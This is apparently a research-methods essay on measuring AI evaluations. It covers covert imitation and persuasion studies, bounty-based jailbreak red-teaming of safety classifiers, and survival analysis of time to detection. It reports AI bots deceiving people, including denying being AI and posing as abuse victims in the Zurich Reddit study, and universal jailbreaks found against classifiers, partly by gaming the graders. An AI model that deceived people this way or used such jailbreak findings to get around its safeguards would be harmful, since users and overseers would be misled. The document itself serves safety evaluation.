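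In a study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the 20 interrogators and impersonators knew that somebody in the chat was posing as a friend, but thought the impostor would be another friend. Before revealing the truth, the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI, and six participants said they had suspected it. The researchers point out that they have no matching figure for the session's all-human round, so some of the six might have said the same with no AI there.

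None of these experiments measured the effect of a warning directly, by randomly warning half of the participants and giving everyone the same machine. Jones and Bergen argue that machines would probably deceive people at least as often in everyday life as in their own tests, where the judges were alert. Both theories support that, but it remains an inference.

### What a warning costs

Warning people that an AI may be present makes them suspect humans as well as machines. The clearest evidence comes from verdicts on human witnesses, shown in the table, which includes two studies not discussed earlier. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges assessed recorded spoken dialogues and correctly identified 70 per cent of those between two people. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with an Indian crisis helpline whose counsellors were all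 human.

| Setting | When people had to consider an AI | Humans taken for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Human or Not | Before the chat | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | Before the chat | 37% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Before the chat | 33% |
| *Human or Machine?* | Before listening | 30% |
| Yan and colleagues | After the chat | 28%, or 33% without "not sure" answers |
| Shah and colleagues | Never, unless it occurred to them | 1.5% said so |

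Yan and colleagues' participants did not know while they chatted that an AI might be present, yet they accused humans of being AI about as often as judges who knew from the start. The researchers' question probably had the same effect as a warning. A study that keeps people unaware and then asks them to identify the AI therefore measures what they can work out afterwards, which may be quite different from what they suspected during the chat.

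The helpline data are a better measure of unprompted suspicion, though they miss clients who had doubts and kept quiet. Clients grew suspicious when counsellors didn't answer their questions, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or replied slowly, all of which busy people also do. Shah and colleagues note that some of the suspicion may have been about the automated messages the helpline sent at the start of many conversations. Even so, more than one client in a hundred openly suspected a human counsellor of being a bot, while the Zurich team reports that nobody openly suspected its bots.

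Suspicion on the helpline rose from 0.8 per cent of conversations in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025. People who are told nothing therefore don't have fixed expectations, and an experiment on them in 2026 doesn't repeat the same experiment from 2024. Jones and Bergen make a related point about warned judges, that a sensible reply was good evidence of a human when AI systems were poor. The better people think machines are, the less a sensible reply proves, and the more often they mistake humans for machines.

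The harm from false accusations depends on how rare machines are. Suppose that 1,000 people chat online, ten of them with a machine, and that a warning makes them behave like Jones and Bergen's judges. Those judges called GPT-4 a machine 46 per cent of the time and called humans machines 33 per cent of the time. The 1,000 people would then catch about five machines and falsely accuse about 327 humans. People who knew that only one partner in a hundred was a machine ought to accuse far fewer, which is a reason to state that share whenever a warning is necessary.

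People accused of being an AI can do little to prove that they are human. On the helpline, 84 per cent of counsellors facing suspicion reassured the client, and 55 per cent of the reassured clients became less suspicious. But a denial is evidence only if machines deny being an AI less often than people do. In the romance-scam study, three commercial models told to stay in character each answered five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times per version, and none of the 300 answers admitted it. If people always deny it too, the likelihood ratio of a denial is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, the denial should not change the judge's suspicion.

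Organisers can measure how a warning affects false accusations by running sessions with no AI present, warning a random half of the participants, and comparing how often each half mistakes a human for an AI. Sessions that mix humans and machines can't isolate this effect, because people may judge a human differently after meeting a machine. The warning "an AI may be present" is truthful in an all-human session if other sessions include an AI, but "exactly one of your two partners is an AI" would be a lie. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false accusations from 20 to 30 per cent, organisers would need about 290 people in each half, with one verdict each.

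### What the label "AI" does to a text

If organisers tell judges that a text comes from an AI, they can no longer test whether judges detect it, and the disclosure may change how judges rate the text. In their review of earlier work, Shah and colleagues report that blinded reviewers found AI-assisted messages more human and empathetic than messages written by people alone. Yet people rate messages lower when they suspect AI involvement, whether or not they are right.

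The label seems to affect persuasion less. Shah and colleagues also cite *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025), whose title gives its finding. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a chatbot with no label, one with an AI label and one that disclosed that it was trying to persuade. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The trial can't show how an AI label affects people who don't know they are talking to a chatbot, because 98 per cent of those who saw no label already knew.

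Because of effects like these, researchers who compare AI with human writing often keep the raters blind. Suppose AI replies really are 0.3 points better on a seven-point scale, and people take off 0.5 points when they know or think an AI wrote something. Raters who see the source will score the AI 0.2 points below the humans. Blind raters will still guess. If they suspect that an AI wrote 32 per cent of the AI's replies and 28 per cent of the human ones, the same rates at which Yan and colleagues' participants suspected their AI and human teammates, the penalty will fall almost equally on both and the AI will score 0.28 points higher.

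Blinding works less well if raters can recognise the AI, so it is worth asking them to guess the source after scoring. Researchers can also label half of each kind of text "human" and half "AI" to separate the effect of the words from that of the label, though half of the labels are then false. Blind ratings are the wrong measure for predicting how customers will react to a chatbot that tells them it is an AI.

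### Consent and debriefing

Judges normally have to be told about the AI before they can consent to a study, and then they are no longer unaware of it. The Zurich team decided that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and asked neither the users nor the forum's moderators. Its bots claimed to be, among others, a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that they often help researchers who ask first, and that this team had manipulated members instead of observing them.

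Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, wrote that "manipulating people in online communities using deception, without consent, is not 'low risk'". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The University of Zurich's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers.

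As a compromise, participants in the laboratory studies agreed to take part and have their data recorded, but the researchers didn't tell them that an AI was involved until the end. The ethics board for the romance-scam study allowed this because the risk was no greater than that of everyday messaging, disclosure would have ruined the experiment and no honest alternative would have worked. It also required the researchers to debrief participants immediately and let them delete their data. The researchers screened for severe distress, banned links and calls, reviewed the chats twice a day and had rules for stopping.

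Researchers can debrief only the people they can reach. Laboratory researchers can speak to every participant, but the Zurich team had no way to find everyone who had read its comments. Debriefing can also hurt participants, one of whom said in the romance-scam study, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". It may not undo a change of mind either, so persuasion researchers sometimes check. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants whom the model had argued towards a conspiracy theory went through a two-stage correction and then rated their belief again.

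Researchers could get closer to real consent by asking participants to accept that the study will mislead them about something, without saying what. This might make participants a little more suspicious, and researchers could measure how much by running all-human sessions. Drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking a community's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive research that might help them. The reader expected most members of r/changemyview to refuse, but thought an expected refusal is never a good reason not to ask.

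## How do the choice and briefing of testers change the results of red-team evaluations?

Unlike people in a covert study, red-teamers all know that they are attacking an AI. They differ in how well they understand language models and how much they know about the forbidden subject, such as chemistry. The organiser decides their pay, time and level of access, and what to tell them about the safeguards.

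In an imitation test, the organiser usually averages over the judges. An average makes less sense in red-teaming, because one tester who finds a working method can publish it for everyone to use. The result therefore depends mostly on the best testers. If an ordinary tester has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking a system and a specialist has a 20 per cent chance, fifty ordinary testers have about a 5 per cent chance between them, a quarter of the specialist's.

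A jailbreak is a method for getting a model to answer a request it should refuse. Evaluators worry most about a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole set of forbidden requests. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of red-teaming with paid members of the public. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up of classifiers, programs that read users' messages and the model's replies and block anything that looks like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

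The company invited 405 people from 800 applications, choosing those whose written answers a Claude model had scored highly for effort, skill and ethics. Most had tried to jailbreak language models before, and some looked for software flaws full time. About 183 took an active part. Screening for ethics is a reasonable precaution in a project about weapons, but it tends to exclude the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

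Testers had to find one method that would get answers to ten set questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a version of the model without safeguards. The testers had a description of how the system worked. For most of the programme, they also learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

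None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 reports as invalid, off topic or superseded, and found that nine of the rest answered more than six questions. When they counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that testers spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly $3,000 of it for answering the survey. The rest averages about $20 an hour, but most testers earned little or nothing, so the programme suited hobbyists and people willing to gamble on a large prize better than professionals who charge by the hour. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks, and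 note that the programme paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, which gave testers no reason to go further.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug in the software around the classifiers and left it out of the results. That is fair for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The tested version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical and should have made it harder to get past.

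The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), covers four systems, each with eight target questions and the same requirement of half the unprotected model's score. It defines a method as a high-risk vulnerability if the method gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Practice questions and marking guides |
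|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | No |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The production version was also practical, since it refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it.

The briefing changed halfway through the series. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions and their marking guides, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and paid less for methods that worked on only a few questions. It also replaced four of the eight questions. Better-informed and better-paid testers should find more, so the low counts for the newer systems are stronger evidence of robustness than the same counts would have been under the earlier terms, unless the new questions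 were harder. Sharma and colleagues had found large differences between questions, with only four reports getting a passing answer to the hardest of their ten and more than thirty getting one to the easiest.

The counts are also small. If the production version were as weak as the older design, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage system, they would find one or none 48 per cent of the time, so the data can't show that the production version is stronger than the two-stage one. These calculations also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat attempts as independent, and a tester who makes a thousand attempts is often refining a single idea.

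### Do better testers find more?

The two-stage system gives the most direct comparison of two groups of testers. In 569,000 attempts, the bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would therefore have been misleading. The footnote does not give the experts' number or hours, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from skill and how much from tools or time.

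FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has data on the value of expertise, but it compared two ways of building attacks, not two groups of people. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the organisation collected more than 60 published techniques and combined them into 1,000 attacks assembled at random by a program and another 500 assembled with expert guidance. FAR.AI ran all of them against four leading models and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

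| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert guidance produced about 12 times as many successes per attack as random search against Grok, and about 26 times as many against Gemini. It made existing weaknesses much easier to exploit but did not reveal new ones. The technical paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that experts did best in the same places as random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two methods' success rates across the ten combinations of model and subject area.

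The experts failed against the other two models, but they were working from a list of published techniques, which developers can also read. Their failure therefore does not show that expertise is useless against a strong safeguard. FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards alongside the results, and accepts that a model that meets it is not necessarily secure.

Other testers did much better against GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's published safety documentation by the security company Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. AISI is a government body that tests leading models, and it had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning that it could see some of the system's inner workings, which ordinary users can't. OpenAI may also have fixed what AISI found before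 FAR.AI ran its tests. Even so, the differences in method and access are large enough to explain why two competent organisations got opposite results when they tested models of the same family in the same summer.

Comparing groups of testers is harder when they all fail. SC Media reports on three efforts for the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak, and only two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced nothing. The specialist firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get a different Claude model with the same safeguards to produce ransomware, and also failed.

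The specialists' failure adds very little evidence. The public found one narrow jailbreak per 500 hours, and at that rate the chance of finding one in 20 hours would be only 4 per cent. Even specialists who were 25 times as fast would find none in 20 hours 37 per cent of the time.

### Attacking skill and subject knowledge

Skill with language models and knowledge of the forbidden subject don't always go together. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores the two separately. One part of the score measures whether the output would help hacking experts or only novices. Another measures how much skill with language models a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack, and a jailbreak can score high on one part and low on the other.

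Feedback from the organiser can partly replace subject knowledge. In the 2025 programme, a tester who knew no chemistry still learned which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker without technical training, the kind the safeguard was meant to stop, would get no such help and could not easily judge a reply. The marking guides that Anthropic supplied for the later systems gave testers even more help. None of these studies varied attacking skill and subject knowledge separately, so they can't show which matters more.

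For some kinds of harm, the relevant knowledge comes from personal experience. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions in which 20 members of stereotyped groups tried for 45 minutes to make language models produce harmful output. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous, so the success rate was between 63 and 80 per cent, depending on how the ambiguous attempts are counted. Because the figures cover only one group of testers, they don't show how much the testers' backgrounds helped. The testers reported high effort and found the work emotionally taxing.

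### How long do the UK's experts need?

UK AISI has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, and it usually measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The main public figures are in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, that experts tried to jailbreak to get help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than 7 hours to jailbreak the second, roughly 40 times as long.

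The expert needed ten minutes for the first system, using a weakness that was already public, and seven hours for the second, which required inventing a new method. The ten minutes therefore mostly measure how quickly a professional can look something up, and a person with the same information but less training might not have needed much longer. The seven hours depend more on the expert's own skill. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but the report does not include a test with novices.

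The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time needed varied greatly from one developer's systems to another's, and attacks were often much easier for requests outside biological misuse. Testers very quickly broke the safeguards of models whose weights anyone can download, because users can switch some of those safeguards off. An evaluation's designer could therefore report that safeguards are improving fast or hardly at all, depending on which systems and subjects the testers attack.

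More recent figures don't extend the 2025 trend. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature from 2026, reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but that comparison covered a different subject and may have tested another company's system. The institute's experts have presumably also become better, and they now use programs that send a chatbot thousands of prompts automatically. They probably get more done in an hour in 2026 than they did in 2024, so a system that takes them the same number of hours to break may be stronger.

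### What does a failed attack prove?

Testers' expertise and inside knowledge affect what a red-team result implies about other attackers. If a novice breaks a system in an afternoon, an expert can presumably do it too, but if an expert with inside knowledge breaks it, a novice without that knowledge may still be unable to. If experts fail despite ample time and access, novices with less of both will probably fail as well, but a failure by novices is no evidence about experts.

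A company that wants to show that its model is safe should use testers who are stronger than the attackers it fears, while critics who want to show that a model is unsafe make their best case with weak testers. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists the attackers it is concerned about as novices who want to make known biological threats, experts who want to do so with less effort, and small groups of moderately skilled hackers who go after poorly defended targets. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Ten hobbyists could fairly test whether the model resists the novices, but not whether it resists the experts.

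However, testers can be strong in some respects and weak in others. A specialist in jailbreaking may not think of a question that a virologist would ask at once, and both may miss an insult that a member of the targeted group would recognise. "At least as able" therefore has to mean at least as able in every respect that matters to the attack.

The number of testers also limits the conclusion. If one person in 60 could have broken Anthropic's 2025 classifiers under the conditions of the programme, a group of 183 active testers would have included no such person about 5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that fewer than one in 60 people like the testers could have done it. But if one in 500 could, there was still a 69 per cent chance that the group included none of them. A popular chatbot has many millions of users, and it takes only one of them to break the classifiers.

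Testers' total hours can also overstate how hard they tested a safeguard. The 183 active testers in 2025 spent about 26 hours each. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the single-classifier system, the only jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions took one tester 100 hours to find. If an attack needs 100 hours of one person's accumulated work, 183 people who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, even though their combined time is 47 times as long. A dozen people working full time for ten weeks would spend about the same total but test the safeguard harder.

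Testers' access and knowledge of the defence also affect the results. Someone who knows how a safeguard works can target the parts that look weak, so when testers with a full description fail to break it, that is stronger evidence of its strength than when outsiders fail. But outsiders more closely resemble most real attackers, and their results are a better guide to how long the safeguard would last if nobody leaked the details. An organiser who can afford it could run both kinds of test on the same system.

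### Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

A tester who gets a long and confident answer about nerve agents may not know whether it would work, and neither would most graders. In the Anthropic studies, the grader was a language model with a rubric. To write the rubric, the researchers collected answers from a model with no safeguards and had a language model list the key facts those answers shared. The grader then counted how many of these facts appeared in the tester's answer.

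This method is cheap and consistent, but it rewards answers that resemble the unprotected model's. If that model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake goes into the rubric, and a correct answer that takes another route could lose marks. When Sharma and colleagues read the high-scoring answers themselves, they found that many contained the expected terms but not enough context for anyone to carry out the procedure. They concluded that the testers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguard, and that the count of successful answers was probably too high.

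As a control, Sharma and colleagues also sent a random sample of the testers' prompts to models with and without the safeguards. The model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to only about 16 per cent of the prompts, and the model with the full set of classifiers to 0.5 per cent. The classifiers clearly helped, but about 84 per cent of the prompts failed even without them. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer earned marks. The 0.5 per cent figure alone would therefore make the classifiers look more effective than they were.

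Some successful jailbreaks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, using difficult multiple-choice science questions instead of dangerous ones. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and to 32.3 per cent under the other, where guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. A jailbroken model's answers may look as expert as before, so only a grader who knows the subject or has an answer key can tell how much the attack gained.

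Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by giving a technique a lower score if it produces many outputs and only an expert can pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still needs the knowledge that the model was supposed to supply. The grader must also know what is already public. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became known in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been rated severe. The same output would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

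Judgements like these leave room for disputes between tester and grader. SecurityWeek describes a researcher who shared what appeared to be evidence of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company may well have been right, but it was judging an attack on its own product. The wording of a result can depend on the same judgement. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether there were less severe ones.

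One check on graders is to have two of them mark the same answers independently. When successful attacks are rare, the share of answers on which the graders agree can be misleadingly high. Suppose each grader calls five of 100 answers dangerous, but only two answers are called dangerous by both. They gave the same verdict on 94 answers, but two graders who each picked five answers at random would agree on about 90. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is only 0.37 here, and the number of successful attacks could be anywhere from two to eight.

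Two graders without chemistry training can both accept the same plausible but wrong recipe, so high agreement doesn't prove that graders are right. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to grade at least a sample of the answers. OpenAI had specialists in biology and cybersecurity, as well as its own employees, validate the examples it used to test its automatic monitors. In a red-team evaluation, experts are most useful for grading answers just above and just below the pass mark, and any that would turn a narrow jailbreak into a universal one.

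## How can time to detection be defined and estimated?

UK AISI's figures of ten minutes and seven hours compare two safeguards by how long an expert took to break them. An imitation test could similarly report how long a machine passes as human. Any such figure depends on when the clock starts, what it counts, which event stops it, and how researchers treat tests that end before that event. Two teams that made different choices could report times that differ by a factor of two for the same conversations.

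### What a definition has to fix

Time to detection depends on when the clock starts, which is unclear when the judge learns something partway through. In the romance-scam study, participants messaged an AI for a week without identifying it, but most picked it out once the researchers announced that one partner was an AI. Their time to detection was seven days counted from the first message, or a few minutes counted from the announcement. The start is just as unclear for red-teamers, because UK AISI's ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding the published weakness.

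Time to detection can be measured in minutes, messages, exchanges (a message and its reply), tester hours or dollars. Counting minutes favours a machine that replies slowly, because it reveals less in the same time. Counting exchanges removes that advantage but ignores slowness as a clue. In *Identity from the Outside*, a proposal for studying AI imitations of particular people, Brunet (2026) argues that researchers should control calendar time and the number of exchanges separately, because each can expose a different weakness. An imitation may give itself away over six months because nothing ever happens to it, or over ten thousand exchanges because it contradicts itself. Brunet knows of no study in which researchers recorded when judges detected such an imitation over weeks or months of contact.

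Defining the event that counts as detection needs the most care. It could be the judge's first suspicion, the first stated verdict, or the first correct verdict that the judge then keeps to the end. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen asked judges to pick the human after every exchange, to rate their confidence, and to give a final verdict at the end, so their data could support any of these definitions. Judges were right in 37 per cent of the 178 verdicts they gave along the way, and they averaged about five verdicts each. If the verdicts were independent, the chance of being right at least once in five would be 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90 per cent. Only 47 per cent were right at the end. Using time to the first correct verdict would therefore make judges who, as a group, couldn't identify the machine look like quick and successful detectors.

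Suspicion also comes in degrees. After the video calls that Barrington and colleagues ran, 3 per cent of participants said they had needed more than five minutes to realise that they were talking to an AI. One of them added that the odd mouth movements "gave it away from the very beginning". That person's time to detection is a few seconds if detection means noticing a clue, and over five minutes if it means concluding that the caller is an AI. Most participants, 80.5 per cent, said they had needed ten seconds or less, which is also hard to interpret. The agent spoke first and its turns lasted 17 seconds on average, so these participants were reporting that they had known before it finished its greeting. They may well have noticed something odd about the face that early, but they could hardly have tested whether the caller was an AI.

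Letting judges decide when to stop doesn't show exactly when they detect the machine either. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their interrogators took over five minutes to find the machine and longer still to tell the man from the woman. The researchers suggest that shorter limits may explain why machines passed in other studies. But they recorded the time when interrogators announced a verdict, so someone who was sure after three minutes and spent another nine checking would count as twelve minutes. The recorded times are therefore an upper limit on how long people needed.

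### Why averaging the detected cases misleads

Many tests end before the judge has identified the machine, and averaging only the times of the detections that did happen leaves those tests out. *LLM Roleplay* (2024), a study of how well language models simulate the people who use chatbots, reports a similar measure. Twenty people each compared 40 pairs of dialogues, and the study gives the number of utterances they needed to recognise the simulation, counting only the dialogues in which they detected it. GPT-4 had the highest number, which the study takes to mean that people needed longer to recognise it.

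Suppose that judges catch machine A in 90 of 100 conversations, after six exchanges on average, and machine B in 10 of 100, after three exchanges on average. The average over detected cases makes A look like the better imitation, although B fooled nine judges in ten. (*LLM Roleplay* also compares how often people detected each model, which avoids the worst of this.)

When a test ends before the judge detects the machine, statisticians call the observation censored. It is still useful, because a machine that is undetected after 15 minutes has a time to detection of more than 15 minutes. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they solve it with a survival curve. Here the curve gives the share of machines that judges haven't yet detected at each moment. The usual way to estimate it is the method Kaplan and Meier published in 1958.

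Take ten conversations with a limit of 15 minutes. Judges detect the machine at 2, 4, 4, 7 and 11 minutes. One conversation breaks off at 9 minutes because of a lost connection, and four reach 15 minutes without a detection. At each detection, divide the number of detections by the number of conversations still running, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by the curve's previous value:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

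where dᵢ is the number of detections at a given moment and nᵢ is the number of conversations still running just before it.

| Minute | Still running, undetected | Detected | Share detected at this moment | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The conversation that broke off counts as undetected up to minute 9 and then leaves the calculation, so only five conversations remain at minute 11. The final value would be 0.44 if that conversation were excluded entirely, and 0.50 if it were counted as undetected to the end.

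The median time to detection is the moment when the curve first falls to a half or below, here 11 minutes. The restricted mean is the average time a machine lasts within the limit, and it equals the area under the curve:

2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.48 = 10.2 minutes.

The average of the five detected cases is 5.6 minutes, barely half of either figure.

The median can't be estimated until judges have detected half the machines. If the judge who succeeded at minute 11 had failed, the curve would have stopped at 0.60 and the organisers could have said only that the median was over 15 minutes. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which measured how many rounds language models stay consistent under adversarial pressure, has the same problem. It reports a median of 4.2 rounds for high-risk conversations but only "7.8+" for low-risk ones, because the conversations ended after about eight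 rounds. A restricted mean can always be calculated, but it depends on the time limit. The same ten conversations have a restricted mean of 4.5 minutes if the limit is 5, so restricted means from a five-minute test and a fifteen-minute test can't be compared.

A curve estimated from ten conversations is also very imprecise. The standard method, Greenwood's formula, gives the curve's final value of 0.48 a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.80.

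The method assumes that conversations that end early are like those that continue. A dropped connection probably fits this assumption, but a judge closing the window because the other party is obviously a bot violates it. If the judge did that at minute 9, the ending should count as a detection, and the curve should end at 0.40.

Treating "human" verdicts as censored causes a worse error when judges choose when to stop. Suppose ten judges each question a machine. Five decide at minute 3 that it is human, and the other five decide at minute 5 that it is a machine. If the "human" verdicts are censored, only five conversations are still running at minute 5, and all of them end in detection. The estimated share of machines still undetected therefore falls to zero, although half the judges were fooled. The simplest remedy is to count the machines that fooled their judges as undetected until the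 end of the test.

### The hazard

The fourth column of the table gives the hazard, the chance that a judge detects a machine at a given moment if the judge hasn't already done so. Unlike the median, the hazard can be used to judge whether another five minutes would be worthwhile. A hazard that stays high suggests that it would, but if the hazard drops to zero, judges have run out of ideas for detecting the machine.

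Researchers can estimate the hazard at each exchange with ordinary logistic regression. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for AI agents that could wait up to 20 steps before making a "claim" that ended the task. The data have one row for every step each agent survived, and the model includes a separate baseline for each step and terms for the experimental conditions. The same approach would suit an imitation test in which the judge gives a verdict after every exchange.

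The hazard can fall, though, even if no judge gets any worse. Suppose that half the judges have a 30 per cent chance of detecting the machine at each exchange and the other half have a 3 per cent chance. The average hazard starts at 16.5 per cent. The better judges tend to finish first, so the hazard among the remaining judges falls to 7.4 per cent by the sixth exchange and 4 per cent by the eleventh. The machine would seem to become more convincing as the conversation went on. Brunet's proposed design deals with this by giving each judge, each imitation and each imitated person a separate effect in the survival model, which requires every judge to take part in several tests.

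### Spot The Bot

*Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest attempt to apply these methods to human judges. The researchers wanted a cheap way to rank chatbots. They had pairs of bots talk to each other, mixed those conversations with conversations between two people, and paid crowdworkers to label each speaker "human", "bot" or "unsure". The crowdworkers were displaced judges who read only the beginning of a conversation. They saw the first 2, 3 or 5 exchanges in two of the three sets of conversations, and the first 1, 2 or 3 in the third, which had shorter dialogues. Nobody judged the same conversation at more than one length.

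With this design, nobody observes the moment of detection. If a reader of three exchanges says "bot", the giveaway could have come in any of the three. Deriu and colleagues recorded such a detection as falling between the start and exchange 3, which is known as interval censoring. If the reader says "human" or "unsure", the bot survived at least three exchanges, and its detection time is right-censored at 3, meaning it is known only to be longer than that. Turnbull's estimator, a relative of the Kaplan–Meier method, then finds the survival curve that makes all the labels together most likely.

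In their set of everyday dialogues, judges called the best bot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, human in 30 per cent of two-exchange segments, 34 per cent of three-exchange segments and 22 per cent of five-exchange segments. A survival curve can't rise, because a machine detected by exchange 2 can't become undetected by exchange 3. If these were the only data, with equal numbers of segments at each length, the estimator would average the first two figures and put the curve at 32 per cent for both lengths. The real curve is somewhat higher, because "unsure" also counts as survival. Averaging the figures treats a change of mind as noise, which is reasonable when different readers judge different segments, but a single interrogator may have good reasons to withdraw a suspicion.

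Deriu and colleagues compared the curves with a log-rank test, which checks whether two groups' detections are spread over time as they would be if both had the same curve. They also fitted a Cox model to find out which qualities helped a bot to last. The Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox, has the form

hazard for a bot with qualities x = baseline hazard × e^(βx),

so each quality multiplies the hazard by a constant factor, and the baseline can have any shape. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, a bot that has lasted so far is twice as likely to be caught. More fluent bots lasted longer, and fluency was a significant factor for the weakest one in all three sets of conversations. Sensible replies also helped, while specific ones mostly made no difference. However, the same person decided whether a speaker was a bot and rated its fluency, so a reader who had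 already spotted a bot might have marked its language down.

The survival curves ranked the bots in the same order as pairwise win rates, except for one swap between two bots that were not significantly different. A bot won a segment if the reader gave it a more human label than they gave its partner. Because the win rates and survival curves come from the same labels, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent measures would be. Survival analysis added an absolute measure, since a survival curve depends much less on the opponents than a win rate does.

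Reproducing the ranking took fairly little human time. Deriu and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller samples from their 45 conversations per pair of bots and checked how often the order stayed the same. For the everyday dialogues, 33 conversations per pair gave the same ranking at least 95 per cent of the time, while the other two sets needed over 40. Most of the instability came from near-ties. When they removed either of two closely matched bots from one set, 25 conversations were enough. Each label took a reader about 25 seconds or less, compared with two to four minutes for a person to converse with a bot.

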